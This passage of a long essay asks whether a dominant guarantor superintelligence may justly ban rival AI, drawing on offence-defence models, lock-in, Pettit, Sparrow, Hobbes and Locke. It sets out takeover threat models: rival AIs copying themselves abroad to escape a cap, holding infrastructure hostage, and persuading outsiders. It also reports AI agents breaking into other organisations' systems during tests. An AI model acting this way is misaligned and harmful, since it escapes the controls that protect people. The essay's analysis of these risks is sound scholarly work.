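| 0.001% | 3.6 | None |

The thousandfold cap would hold the rival below 0.06% of the guarantor's resources, which removes the danger in the first three rows but not in the last. Under the cap, the guarantor's safety would depend on how much damage a very weak opponent can do. The guarantor also could not rely on the rival looking dangerous early enough to act, because a rival that grows by doubling makes most of its gains at the end. Even in the race to parity, the rival would have only about 8% of the guarantor's resources four months before it caught up.

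### Attack, defence and scale

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Strategists often express it as a fixed ratio, so that an attacker who needs three dollars for every dollar of defence today will always need three. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. It uses a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D.

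One of their examples concerns zero days, flaws in software that its developers and users do not know about. An attacker gains a zero day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. If the software has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the expected number of zero days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

If there are ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker gets an average of 0.9 zero days when each side puts in one unit and 2.5 when each puts in five. At ten units each, the attacker gets none because the defender has found every flaw. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. The same pattern appears in the paper's model of a ground invasion, where a small defending army leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit, while a large one fills the whole front.

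A guarantor with a million times the rival's resources should be far into the range where defence has the advantage. It could search all its own software and that of the other zones before the rival found a single flaw. The two sides' tools might tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would also favour the defender. But the model assumes that no new flaws are added during the contest. If the guarantor missed one flaw in ten, a rival with one unit of effort would still have a 10% chance of finding a missed flaw.

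Missiles behave differently. In a standard model that Garfinkel and Dafoe use, A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each surviving missile hits with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

With two interceptors per missile, a 50% interception rate and a Q of 1, ten missiles produce an expected 2.5 hits and a hundred produce 25. Ten interceptors per missile would reduce the expected hits from ten missiles to about 0.01, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fill the air around a ship with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way and might destroy one another. If so, a guarantor could not turn a million-to-one lead in resources into a million-to-one lead at the point of attack.

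Garfinkel and Dafoe also list conditions that together ensure that a defender who spends enough will win: the defender can cover every route of attack, full cover on a route defeats any attack there, and an attacker who fails on every route fails overall. They do not claim that all of these are necessary. If a rival invents a new kind of attack, the guarantor does not know to cover that route. The models also have only one round, while a rival in a protected zone could probe, fail, learn and try again. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that the pattern would usually hold with more rounds, but they had not studied this in depth.

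The history of war is some evidence that a guarantor could safely let protected societies build their own superintelligences. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, points out that deaths in war, relative to population, show no long-run trend despite enormous changes in technology, and concludes that AI probably won't upset the balance either. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, accepts that the lack of a trend hints at some kind of stability but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The objection seems right, because if attack became easier, governments might spend more on defence or avoid war, and the death rate could stay the same. The record may also be a poor guide here because it covers only conflicts between human groups, none of which had a million times its opponent's resources or doubled its own every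 month.

Making attack easier does not always leave the parties worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both fare best when defence is much stronger than attack, because attacks are difficult and deterrence takes few arms. When attack is much stronger, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. The states fare worst between these extremes, because they have to arm heavily to deter each other and the wars that do occur are large. This result is little help to a protected zone, because one short war could end its self-government.

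### Where a lead in resources fails

The parity calculation would offer little reassurance against a weapon whose damage does not grow with its owner's resources. An engineered pathogen is the obvious example, because it spreads by itself and the guarantor would have to protect every person in every zone. Herd adds faked messages that trigger nuclear launches and redirected asteroids. He quotes Eli Tyre, who argues that a pivotal act is needed only if conflict between powerful AIs settles on a weapon that favours either the attacker or the cleverer side, and that someone can develop and use cheaply or quietly. Tyre thinks these assumptions are very reasonable, since selection pushes conflict towards such weapons.

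If weapons like these exist, the last row of the table is the realistic one. But the danger then comes from the weapon, so the guarantor could forbid the weapon and allow the AI. This works if making the weapon requires something visible, such as a laboratory or a rocket. It fails if a capable AI could make the weapon with equipment that the zone's hospitals already have, because the guarantor would then have to watch every hospital.

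Taking hostages could turn the guarantor's promise of protection against it. Suppose the university's AI came to run the country's power and water, and somebody ordered it to cut both off if the guarantor intervened. The guarantor would win any fight, but the ten million people it exists to protect could die in the process. The threat requires only the country's own infrastructure, so no cap on growth would prevent it. A guarantor known never to yield might deter the threat, but only if the person making it believed the guarantor would let ten million people go without water.

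A rival could also get around the cap by persuasion. It could convince people in other zones to lend it computers or to demand easier terms for the country that built it. It might even convince them, perhaps correctly, that the guarantor was the real danger. The guarantor could stop this only by controlling what the zone's inhabitants and machines say to outsiders, and that interference with speech could be more objectionable than the ban.

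The cap also assumes that the rival stays inside the zone. Software can be copied over an ordinary connection, and a copy running on computers abroad uses their owners' electricity instead of the zone's. With enough copies abroad, the cap no longer applies and the time falls back to 22 months, or possibly less, because taking over existing computers is quicker than building new ones. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so a guarantor could not assume that a rival would stay inside the zone.

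To tolerate AI projects, a guarantor would therefore need to forbid weapons of mass destruction, control of vital services by an untested AI, and the export of AI copies. This would leave the scientists free to train their medical system, and even to make it very capable. But, as with the Gatekeeper, the milder rule could need more surveillance. The guarantor would have to watch networks, borders and laboratories all the time, whereas a ban on large training runs might require watching only the data centres. Some societies might prefer the ban for that reason.

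### Making the first draw permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is about how long a dominant guarantor could last. They define lock-in as an event after which an important feature of the long-term future is much less uncertain than before. They argue that AGI, defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

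The argument has three parts. First, the institution could preserve its goals exactly, because digital error correction makes accidental changes extremely unlikely and copies in many places would survive local disasters. Second, it could keep acting on those goals by testing its AIs often, resetting them to a known state and letting many of them vote on hard cases. Third, it could prevent anyone else from overthrowing it. The paper presents the first and third parts as solid and the second as less certain, since people don't yet know how to give an AI the intended goals and nobody can rule out every source of drift.

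An institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could build loyal AIs that far outnumbered everyone else's, so it could easily watch anyone who might become a threat. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that in practice this surveillance might only have to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a competing institution of similar economic or military strength, or leaving the institution's territory to settle uninhabited parts of space. This list doesn't include ordinary AI research, so on this view a guarantor with a large enough lead needs no general ban, and the university's medical system could go ahead until it began to support a power of comparable size.

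"AGI and Lock-In" claims only that a very long-lasting institution is feasible, and says little about how likely one is. Its strongest conclusion applies if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. A guarantor that one company's AI established by surprise would start with less of that backing. The paper is most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, partly because a society could achieve it through complete stagnation. It gives at least a 20% chance that a society could be stable for a trillion years. Stagnation might also reduce the need for a ban by preventing new routes of attack, but the guarantor would have to halt technological progress in general, and scientists in the protected societies would lose far more than one AI project.

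Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that even such an institution could be threatened by alien civilisations, the eventual end of usable resources and physical catastrophes across the whole universe. The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) makes a similar objection to Bostrom's definition of a singleton, since no agency could prevent the heat death of the universe. The post defines a universal inevitable threat as one that eliminates every possible agency, whatever that agency does. No agency could cause such a threat, because it could have chosen not to. A rival AI is therefore not a universal inevitable threat, since people choose to build it and a sufficiently strong guarantor could in principle have stopped them, however early it had to begin.

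Lock-in makes the guarantor's own flaws matter more. Past governments ended when foreign armies defeated them, their rulers died, or their soldiers changed sides. A dominant AI need not die, has no human soldiers who could change sides, and would face no foreign army if it prevented all rivals. The ban would thus remove the last of the usual ways people have got rid of a bad ruler. A stable institution with poorly chosen and inflexible values could be an existential catastrophe. But people may need some stability to keep anyone else from locking in something worse, and an institution could resist every change except those that come through a few approved channels, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

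### Superintelligences that compete for people

People might depend less on a superintelligence's goodwill if they could leave it for another. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks what would restrain a superintelligence that has no goodwill. It gives human welfare zero weight and wants resources that people own, such as zinc for paperclips. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and it chooses whichever achieves its goal with fewer resources. A guarantor is supposed to care about the people it protects, so the model describes what would still protect them if it did not.

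Thompson begins with an AI weak enough to punish. People will punish theft if they lose less by punishing it than by allowing it, so the AI, expecting this, buys the zinc instead of stealing it. He then supposes the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong superintelligences as rivals nearby. Each can take from the humans in its own area but not from its rivals. In every period, the local AI can steal everything or skim, taking some and leaving enough for people to stay. If it ever steals everything, they permanently move part of their production to a rival's area.

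The AI skims as long as

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

S is what the AI gains from stealing everything once, T is what it gains each period from skimming, and s is its income in each period after a theft. The discount factor δ measures its patience, and when δ is near 1 the AI values the future almost as much as the present. With invented figures of 100 for S, 60 for T and 20 for s, the AI restrains itself when δ is at least 0.5. If T were only 30, δ would have to be at least 0.875.

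Thompson then considers cases where people cannot leave for a rival AI, because one AI is far stronger than the others, the AIs collude, or people cannot move. He argues that a monopolist would still limit what it takes because it has what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest, meaning that it profits in the long run from everything people produce. If it takes everything now, people will have no reason to produce much later. A patient monopolist would therefore tax people as a rational autocrat would. It might also bind itself to a fixed tax or a legal procedure, because people who trust the limit will produce more. A guarantor could have the same selfish reason to keep its promise not to interfere.

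The condition for restraint has the same formula in both cases. Rivals make the AI more cautious only if it loses more from theft when people can leave, which lowers s. With the figures above, a fall in s from 20 to 12 lowers the required patience from 0.5 to about 0.45, a small gain. Exit makes a larger difference when the AI is too impatient to hold back, because people who can flee then lose less in every later period, while people under a monopolist keep losing everything. So in this model exit mainly insures people against a bad ruler, which is close to the reason the university's scientists gave for wanting their own AI.

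In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then refuse to produce more than they need to survive, since the AI cannot steal what does not exist yet. If the AI is patient enough, it pays in advance and people produce the zinc afterwards. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He therefore warns that trying to make AIs safer by giving them short-term goals could backfire.

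A ban on rivals would deliberately create one of those failures. Protected people cannot punish a guarantor, and without rivals they have nowhere else to go, so under Thompson's assumptions only its patience and its interest in their output would restrain it. That interest may be weak if the AI is better than humans at everything. Thompson answers that such an AI might still leave simple work to people to save its own effort for harder tasks. But this assumes that supporting people uses resources worth less than their work, and a superintelligence could presumably build machines that need less land and energy than a human worker. Thompson suggests that people could pay an AI that needs nothing from them to limit the harm it causes them, but they would need to have something it wants.

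The model is a weaker argument for letting the ten million build a rival than it first appears. Thompson's competitors are already as strong as the local AI, whereas a new system at the university would take months or years to offer any refuge, and the guarantor could destroy it at any time during that period. He also assumes that superintelligences cannot rob one another. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, people already behind a superintelligence's defences are safe from the aggressor. If an attacker could break those defences, competition would last only until an AI willing to do so joined it.

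The need for a ban therefore depends largely on whether attack beats defence. If it does, a tolerated rival may eventually destroy the guarantor and every zone. If defence is stronger, people who could reach a rival would have real protection against a bad guardian, but a guarantor that was itself safe might still want the ban to prevent a hell polis.

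## Whether a people barred from advanced AI still governs itself

A guarantor might have sound strategic reasons for a ban and still take something essential from the people it protects. If it stopped the university's project in the country of ten million, the parliament there would go on passing laws and setting taxes. A citizen could nevertheless argue that the country no longer governed itself:

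1. Self-determination includes a people's right to choose its own path of development.
2. Advanced AI will largely decide how rich, knowledgeable and secure a society is.
3. A people that may not build advanced AI will therefore depend permanently on whoever can.
4. A people that depends on another in this way governs itself in name only.

The first premise comes from international law, the second is a forecast, and the conclusion depends on a theory of freedom. Defenders of a ban have a response to each.

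### What international law grants

Article 1 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) contains the standard wording on self-determination, a right by which all peoples "freely determine their political status and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, from the same year, has the same Article 1. The article also allows peoples to dispose of their natural wealth for their own ends, within international law, and prohibits depriving a people of its means of subsistence.

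On this basis, the ten million may make medical AI a national priority and spend their taxes on it. But Article 1 gives them no right to any particular technology, and the neighbouring peoples have the same right to develop freely, which they could not do if the project produced an AI that conquered them. A right to the means of subjugating others would be self-defeating, since the others could claim it too.

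In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a people can expect protection only in choices that all peoples can make at the same time, which he calls its "sovereign liberties". These exclude military, economic or diplomatic interference with other peoples, except perhaps in retaliation. They also exclude one-sided contributions to global harms, such as the rise of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The university's project is more like overusing antibiotics than like interference, because a country that overuses antibiotics means no harm but still puts everyone else at risk.

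By this principle, building a superintelligence is a sovereign liberty if defence is stronger than attack, because every people could then have one without threatening the others, but not if a stronger attack would let a people that built one put the others at its mercy. Pettit also does not count oppressing one's own people as a sovereign liberty, so a hell polis would have no claim to protection in either case.

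Article 15 of the economic and social covenant also gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. In *General comment No. 25* (2020), the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the UN body that monitors the covenant, wrote that this right includes taking part in science and in decisions about its direction, so the public is not "entitled only to enjoy the benefits" of what scientists do. It also said that researchers should be able to set up autonomous institutions and choose their own aims and methods. The committee was discussing the division between scientists and the public, but its reasoning also counts against a world in which a superintelligence does the science and hands people the resulting cures and machines.

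The committee allows limits on this freedom only if they rest on law, promote "the general welfare in a democratic society" and are compatible with the nature of the right. The state must choose the least restrictive measure that could reasonably achieve the aim, and the burden must not outweigh the benefit. Limits on the content of research need an especially strict justification. The committee also presumes strongly against measures that take away scientific freedoms people already have. Where such measures are unavoidable, they may last only as long as necessary.

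A permanent ban on all AI research would probably fail these tests if inspection could keep the other zones safe. A ceiling that the guarantor reviewed from time to time would have a better chance of passing. However, the committee's comparison leaves out privacy, because it counts only restrictions on economic, social and cultural rights, and the right to privacy is in the other covenant. Taken literally, the comparison would favour letting an inspector read every scientist's messages over simply banning large training runs.

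These rules bind the states that joined the covenant, and the committee's comments interpret the covenant but are not binding. A guarantor AI is not a party to it. If the country's government closed the laboratory on the guarantor's orders, it would owe its scientists a justification, though it could reply that it had no choice. That reply would be some evidence that the country governed itself in name only.

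International law comes closest to testing whether self-rule is merely nominal in its rules on colonies. The UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members* (1960) set out when a colonial power could stop reporting to the UN on a territory because its people had reached "a full measure of self-government". A territory could become independent, associate freely with an independent state, or integrate with one on completely equal terms. Integration required equal representation at every level of government, which a guarantor with no human governing bodies could hardly offer.

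Free association looks more promising. The people must choose it freely, through informed and democratic processes, and must be able to write their own constitution without outside interference and change the territory's status later. The ten million could meet the first two conditions. The third is harder, because the guarantor would enforce the ban everywhere, even if they ended their agreement with it. By contrast, the Pacific states with compacts with the United States could end their association and enter a world of other states.

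The principles concern political status and contain no rule about technology, so a ban does not clearly break them. Under them, subordination counts as evidence against self-government only when it is arbitrary, and a guarantor could argue that a well-justified limit applied equally to every zone is not arbitrary. International law therefore supports a people's claim to choose its own development and take part in science, but this falls well short of a right to build a superintelligence.

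### Prosperity without the frontier

The claim that advanced AI will decide a society's fortunes is a forecast, and it can be true in relative terms without being true in absolute ones. Suppose a zone without advanced AI grows by 2% a year while the economy outside grows by 30% (both figures are invented). After 20 years the zone is about 49% richer, and the outside economy is 190 times its original size. The people in the zone have prospered by earlier standards, but the ratio of their economy to the outside one has fallen to 1/128 of what it was.

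Some societies would gladly accept this bargain, as Yudkowsky's pedestrians do when they stay on Earth with twentieth-century technology. Falling behind matters most where people compete, especially for security, but the guarantor is responsible for protecting the zone. It also matters for diseases that only advanced AI can cure. A society can decide to forgo such a cure as part of choosing how it develops, but a ban on looking for one takes that decision away.

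The guarantor could supply the cure, along with much else, but the more it helps, the more the zone stands to lose by displeasing it. Suppose its help raises the zone's annual growth from 2% to 10%. After 20 years, incomes would be 6.7 times their original level. If the guarantor then withdrew its help and incomes fell back to the old path, the zone would immediately lose about 78% of its income. It would probably lose more, because people would have forgotten how to do the work that the guarantor's machines had taken over.

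This matters even if the guarantor threatens nothing. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper on AI and political liberty, draws on Pettit's line that freedom requires there be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without consequences for himself. The paper also describes freedom as a kind of "antipower", by which people hold reciprocal power over those who govern them. One-way help from the guarantor gives the ten million no such power.

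But some gifts are hard to take back. Anyone who can manufacture a vaccine from a published recipe can keep doing so, while the guarantor can shut down a diagnostic service that runs on its computers at any time. A guarantor that wanted to keep the zone independent could share knowledge, train local engineers and leave the factories in local hands. This would not work for everything, because new diseases would need new research, and the guarantor would presumably hold back knowledge that helped people build a rival. Still, a ban on building advanced AI does not by itself make a people permanently dependent on supplies. Their dependence is partly up to the guarantor and partly up to their parliament, which can refuse help if losing it later would do too much harm.

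### Freedom under a friendly guarantor

Even a zone that needed no supplies would live beside a being that could overpower it. Whether this alone makes its self-government nominal depends on what freedom requires. Pettit, drawing on the republican tradition in philosophy, holds that a person is free in a choice only if nobody else has the power to interfere in it at will, without that person's permission or control. He calls such a power domination, whether or not anyone uses it. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it or making a bluff threat.

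Pettit gives the example of a benevolent colonial government, which might protect its subjects from one another very well, but only its own good will would keep it doing so. The subjects would therefore live under an alien will, however kind. He extends the point from persons to peoples, because a state that answers to an outside power subjects its citizens to that power through its laws. He objects to dominating a state because its citizens lose control of it, not because he thinks dominating a corporate body is bad in itself.

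Critics of a ban can therefore answer the objection that every sovereign lives under limits. States accept many limits by treaty, as most have done with nuclear weapons, and Pettit distinguishes constraints that a state opts into from those it does not endorse. The ten million would be exercising their self-government if they accepted a limit by treaty, but the same limit would restrict their self-government if a guarantor they could neither question nor refuse imposed it. Because the difference lies in consent and control, the content of a ban cannot settle whether it restricts self-government.

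Defenders of the guarantor could point out that police carry weapons that ordinary citizens may not own, and few people conclude that the citizens have stopped governing themselves. The comparison shows that a limit need not bind both sides equally to be compatible with self-government. But citizens control the police through courts, budgets and elections, and the protected zones would have no comparable control over the guarantor to make up for the unequal limit.

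In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies the republican view to superintelligence. He starts from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if people are lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow objects that even a well-treated pet is free only as long as its owner allows it. A superintelligence that interfered only in people's interests would still dominate them, because they could not resist it if it changed its mind.

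Sparrow thinks it would help if the AI asked people what they wanted and then did it, but that this would not be enough. He argues that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that those who hold it must justify its use to citizens, and citizens must be able to check it if they are not convinced. Their ultimate check on a government is the ability to overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so its subjects would depend on its continuing to want what is good for them. Even a guarantee that it would never want to harm them would not satisfy Sparrow. It would have to be unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence.

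Sparrow expects people in this position to pander to the AI, much as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them. Pettit similarly judges relations between peoples by whether their representatives can talk straight to one another, with none forced to speak as a supplicant or entitled to speak as a master. Observers could use these tests to check the charge that a country's self-rule is only nominal. The charge would hold if ministers softened every speech and dropped every bill that might annoy the guarantor, even if the guarantor had never intervened, but it would fail if parliament debated the guarantor's decisions openly and sometimes passed laws that the guarantor disliked.

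Sparrow's argument has a serious weakness as support for a right to build a rival, though. He concludes that people should reconsider researching AI at all, and his reasons would apply to a superintelligence built at the national university. The ten million might commission it by a unanimous vote and still be unable to overthrow it afterwards, in which case they would have replaced a foreign master with one they built themselves. A country that acquired an unstoppable AI would also dominate its neighbours from that day, even if it never used the AI against them. The republican objection to the guarantor therefore also applies to a successful rival.

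Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) disputes the value Sparrow places on freedom from domination. Luck points out that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to want God not to exist, because a perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in human choices without human control. Anyone who finds that conclusion unwelcome has to reject one of the premises, and Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free.

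Luck compares two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humans create technologies that corrupt them, and humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that has or nearly has a superintelligence. In one future the AI cannot act against human interests, so humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although its AI dominates people. On this view, the best arrangement would be "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible while leaving the AI able to intervene for the right reasons.

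Luck's case supports a guarantor that stops a zone from conquering others. It gives less support to a standing ban, because the AI in the example waits until humanity has a plan of attack, and the university has none. A defender of the ban would have to argue that waiting is too dangerous. Luck accepts that people under such an AI are less free and denies only that this must be bad, so the disagreement with Sparrow is mainly about the value of freedom. Neither thinks benevolence removes the domination, and Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pet. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

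### A good life with a ceiling

Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes what such a life might be like if everything else went well. In this scenario, humanity survives because a superintelligence cares about it slightly and can look after it using almost none of its resources. Nesov compares this with how people would probably treat an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses if saving it took little effort and were completely safe. Humans would live as well as their small share of resources allowed, and could set themselves challenges. But a given amount of matter can do only so much computation, so with that share no human could ever reach the level of the AIs in charge, however much they enhanced themselves.

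This loss falls on individuals as well as on peoples. Someone in the zone might want to extend her own mind until it rivalled the guarantor's, and a rule against rival AIs would presumably apply to her too. Nesov's ceiling, however, comes from the division of resources, so it would remain even if the guarantor let people build whatever they liked. The small country in the parity calculation faced the same kind of limit, because the matter and energy inside its borders held its AI below 0.06% of the guarantor's resources. Lifting the ban there would give its ten million people better hospitals and more research, but no chance of parity with the guarantor.

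Nesov also denies that life under a superintelligence must be coercive. He argues that humans obey the laws of physics in every detail without having their will coerced, and that weaker minds could likewise make their own decisions inside a world that a superintelligence had arranged. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because a superintelligence, unlike physics, has a will and can change its mind. Pettit defines domination as something that exists only between agents, so a guarantor can dominate people in a way that physical laws cannot.

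His "tough luck" test partly supports Nesov, however. Under this test, citizens who lose out under a law should be able to regard the loss as they would a natural catastrophe, and not as the work of a hostile or partial will. A guarantor that applied one published limit to every zone would come closer to passing than one that judged each project on its merits and granted exceptions. But the test also requires that the citizens themselves set the terms on which the system operates, and a fixed rule that nobody can amend does not meet that condition.

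### Which loss the argument needs

A ban on advanced AI can deprive a people of the technology's benefits and of their independence from the guarantor. Either loss can happen without the other. If every government on Earth honoured a moratorium, no society would have the benefits, but no country would govern itself any less for lacking a technology that nobody else had. Human societies governed themselves for thousands of years without antibiotics. A colony with excellent hospitals paid for by the colonial power would have the benefits of medicine but still not govern itself.

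The charge that such a people governs itself in name only therefore depends on its loss of independence. Losing the benefits of advanced AI may be a serious wrong in its own right, especially to patients who die of curable diseases, but a guarantor can correct that by sharing cures. Sharing cures would not restore independence, and by the arithmetic above it could reduce it.

The university's scientists wanted both the benefits of AI and independence from the guarantor. A capable AI well below the level of a rival would give them their medical system. Only a system that could defend the country against the guarantor would make them independent, and the guarantor has the most reason to forbid that kind of system. A defender of the scientists therefore cannot justify building a rival on the grounds that the medical project is harmless, or justify the medical project by appealing to independence,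 which it would not provide.

### What the ban adds

If the guarantor already dominates the zones merely by existing, the ban may make little difference to them. Even without it, the scientists could work only as long as the guarantor let them. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) develops this view most fully. Rost imagines a superintelligence that has a limited mandate, such as monitoring risks to human survival, and at least tries to carry it out. Human institutions keep full authority over everything else, can override or dissolve the arrangement, and must renew it periodically.

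Rost's argument depends on how expert institutions are held in check today. A central bank may explain itself poorly, but a legislature can question its governor about inflation and replace him. Each check can compensate for weakness in another because legislators, with help from their own economists, can judge the bank's performance. They could not judge a superintelligence that way, so all the checks would weaken together. An override that people could not use in practice would be a formality. Rost concludes that democratic authorisation "becomes nominal" when people cannot meaningfully contest the actions of whatever governs them, and he attributes the domination to the gap in capability itself.

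One could object that Rost built the result into his test by choosing standards from democratic theory that no superintelligence could meet. He replies that existing institutions score differently on the same standards, with central banks largely passing on accountability and a secret sentencing algorithm doing badly on legitimacy. The test can therefore distinguish between human institutions, but it does not show that a people under a superior but well-behaved power has lost all real self-government, because Rost counts failing one standard as failing overall and concedes that existing institutions do not meet all of them perfectly. The ten million's choices about schools, taxes and marriage would still take effect for as long as the guarantor kept its promise, so "in name only" overstates the loss. Luck notes that Pettit allows domination to come in degrees, and a people under a guarantor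 would have less self-government than it seemed to have, but more than a colony whose governor ran its schools.

If domination comes in degrees, a ban can add to it by leaving people with nobody else to turn to. Rost describes how a superintelligence's mandate could grow by ordinary votes, as legislatures that see it do one job well give it others. Suppose a protected country's parliament wants an AI to run the health service. If local scientists may build one, parliament can choose between that system and the guarantor's. Under a strict ban, it must hand the service to the guarantor or do without AI. After twenty such votes, the guarantor might run most of the state without ever having broken the non-interference guarantee.

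A ban could also leave the country unable to check what the guarantor tells it. If the guarantor reported that a neighbouring zone's laboratory had been close to disaster, legislators could not judge the claim themselves. Their own AI might help, even if it were less capable than the guarantor, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Rost mentions research in which weaker supervisors partially oversee stronger AI models. He also suggests that several superintelligences with different objectives could check one another. If the guarantor were a group of that kind, people would lose less under a ban, though they would have to trust that its members were not colluding.

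The remaining loss is the prospect of ever becoming independent, and its size depends on the guarantor's lead. If no zone could ever catch up, the ban would destroy no real prospect of independence, but the guarantor would hardly need it. The complaint about lost independence and the case for the ban are therefore both strongest when a zone could catch up.

But AI well below that level, such as a medical system or an auditor that could never threaten the guarantor, would still give the ten million a choice of supplier and a second opinion. Forbidding it would reduce their self-government for little gain in safety. Much therefore depends on where the guarantor sets the limit. If a useful auditor needed nearly as much capability as a rival, the guarantor could not allow one without accepting much of the danger that the ban was meant to prevent.

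## Consent, time limits and checks on the guarantor

Even a ban set at a sensible level needs a justification that the people under it could accept. Social contract theory, which traces a ruler's authority to an agreement among the ruled, describes a similar bargain, in which people give up their private means of force in return for protection. Its best-known English writers, Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, disagreed about how much people should give up.

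### Hobbes on the means of defence

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a civil war that he blamed on the belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared sovereign power. In its eighteenth chapter, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, people agree with one another to treat everything their chosen ruler or assembly does as their own act. They do this for peace and defence, and Hobbes reasons that "whosoever has right to the end has right to the means". He concludes that the sovereign must judge what threatens the peace and may act before any harm occurs. The sovereign must also keep command of the army, because without it nobody could carry out the law courts' judgments.

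A guarantor could make nearly the same argument against the university's AI. It would say that it cannot be responsible for the safety of every zone if it lacks the power to stop a system that might destroy that safety, or if ten million people can overrule its judgement of the danger. Parliament's lawful approval of the scientists' budget would not help them, because Hobbes thought that two authorities both claiming the final word on defence were the beginning of a civil war.

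The same reasoning undermines the non-interference guarantee. Hobbes denied that a sovereign can make a binding covenant with its subjects, because no judge stands above both sides to decide whether the sovereign has broken it. Without force behind them, covenants are "but words and breath". He added that if a sovereign appears to give away an essential power without giving up sovereignty altogether, the grant is void. On this view, a guarantor's promise to leave AI research alone would lapse as soon as the research became dangerous. Later in *Leviathan*, Hobbes also wrote that a sovereign breaches its duty if it transfers or lays aside any of these powers.

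The argument has no natural stopping point. Hobbes reasons that because people act on their opinions, the sovereign must also decide which doctrines are safe, who may speak to crowds, and who examines books before publication. By the same reasoning, a guarantor could go from forbidding a rival AI to forbidding lectures on machine learning, and then speeches against the ban.

Hobbes expected readers to object that subjects would be miserable under such a power. He replied that the worst any government does to its people in general is hardly noticeable beside the horrors of civil war, and that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because a ruler's strength depends on the subjects' vigour. The second reply fails for a guarantor that draws no strength from human beings. The first is stronger, because almost any tolerable guardian would be better than conquest by an aggressive AI.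 But it only supports having a guarantor rather than none, and the scientists could accept the guarantor and still ask why it needs such a wide ban.

### Locke and the lions

John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), objected that people who accept an absolute ruler guard against polecats and foxes, yet think it safe to be devoured by lions. He granted that absolute monarchies have laws and judges to settle subjects' quarrels, but replied that anyone who owns working animals also stops them from killing one another, out of self-interest. He added that if a subject asks what protects people from the ruler, the ruler's flatterers call the question rebellion.

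Locke thought a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others was much worse off than a person exposed to the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men. The commander's force may be 100,000 times greater, but nothing makes his will any better than theirs. People who submit to him "have disarmed themselves, and armed him". This argument does not depend on power corrupting those who hold it. Yudkowsky suggested in 2001 that only humans are corruptible by power, but this does not answer Locke, because an incorruptible guarantor could have had poor aims from the start.

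Locke's comparison weakens when the separate parties are superintelligences. Each of the 100,000 men is fairly harmless to the community because the others can overpower him. If attack is easier than defence, a single aggressive AI might destroy all the others, so any zone that builds a superintelligence could endanger the rest. The comparison favours letting zones build their own only if the remaining AIs, or the guarantor, could contain an aggressor.

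Locke did not reject absolute power in every setting. He wrote that a general may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon and hang him for deserting, but cannot take a farthing of his money, because taking it would do nothing to preserve the army. A guarantor with similar powers could shut down a dangerous training run without appeal, but would have no say over taxes, schools or newspapers. Unlike Hobbes's argument, this sets a limit on the ban. But a general answers to a government that can court-martial him, and nobody could do that to the guarantor.

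Locke held that when rulers betray their trust and no judge on earth can decide the matter, the people may "appeal to heaven", which in practice means taking up arms. In his view they can never give up this right, because nobody may hand his own preservation over to another's absolute will. He also held that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as escape it, and that it would be a mockery to tell them they may resist only once it is complete. This is the best support the scientists could find in Locke. An AI that answers to their own voters might be the only thing that could stop a guarantor that broke its word, and they could not start building one afterwards.

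Yet the guarantor could also cite Locke. He argued that a traveller may kill a robber who demands his purse at swordpoint, even if the purse is almost empty, because a dead man cannot go to court. But the traveller may not even hurt a man who keeps £100 entrusted to him and draws a sword only to stop the traveller from taking it back. The traveller's life is not in danger then, so he has time to recover the money through the courts. Like the traveller facing the robber, a guarantor facing a rival would have no time to appeal to anyone. But Locke's robber is already threatening a life, and neither a research budget nor a guarantor that has so far kept its promises does that. Neither side would be justified in attacking now, but the ban leaves the guarantor able to act later and takes that ability away from the people.

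### The commitment problem

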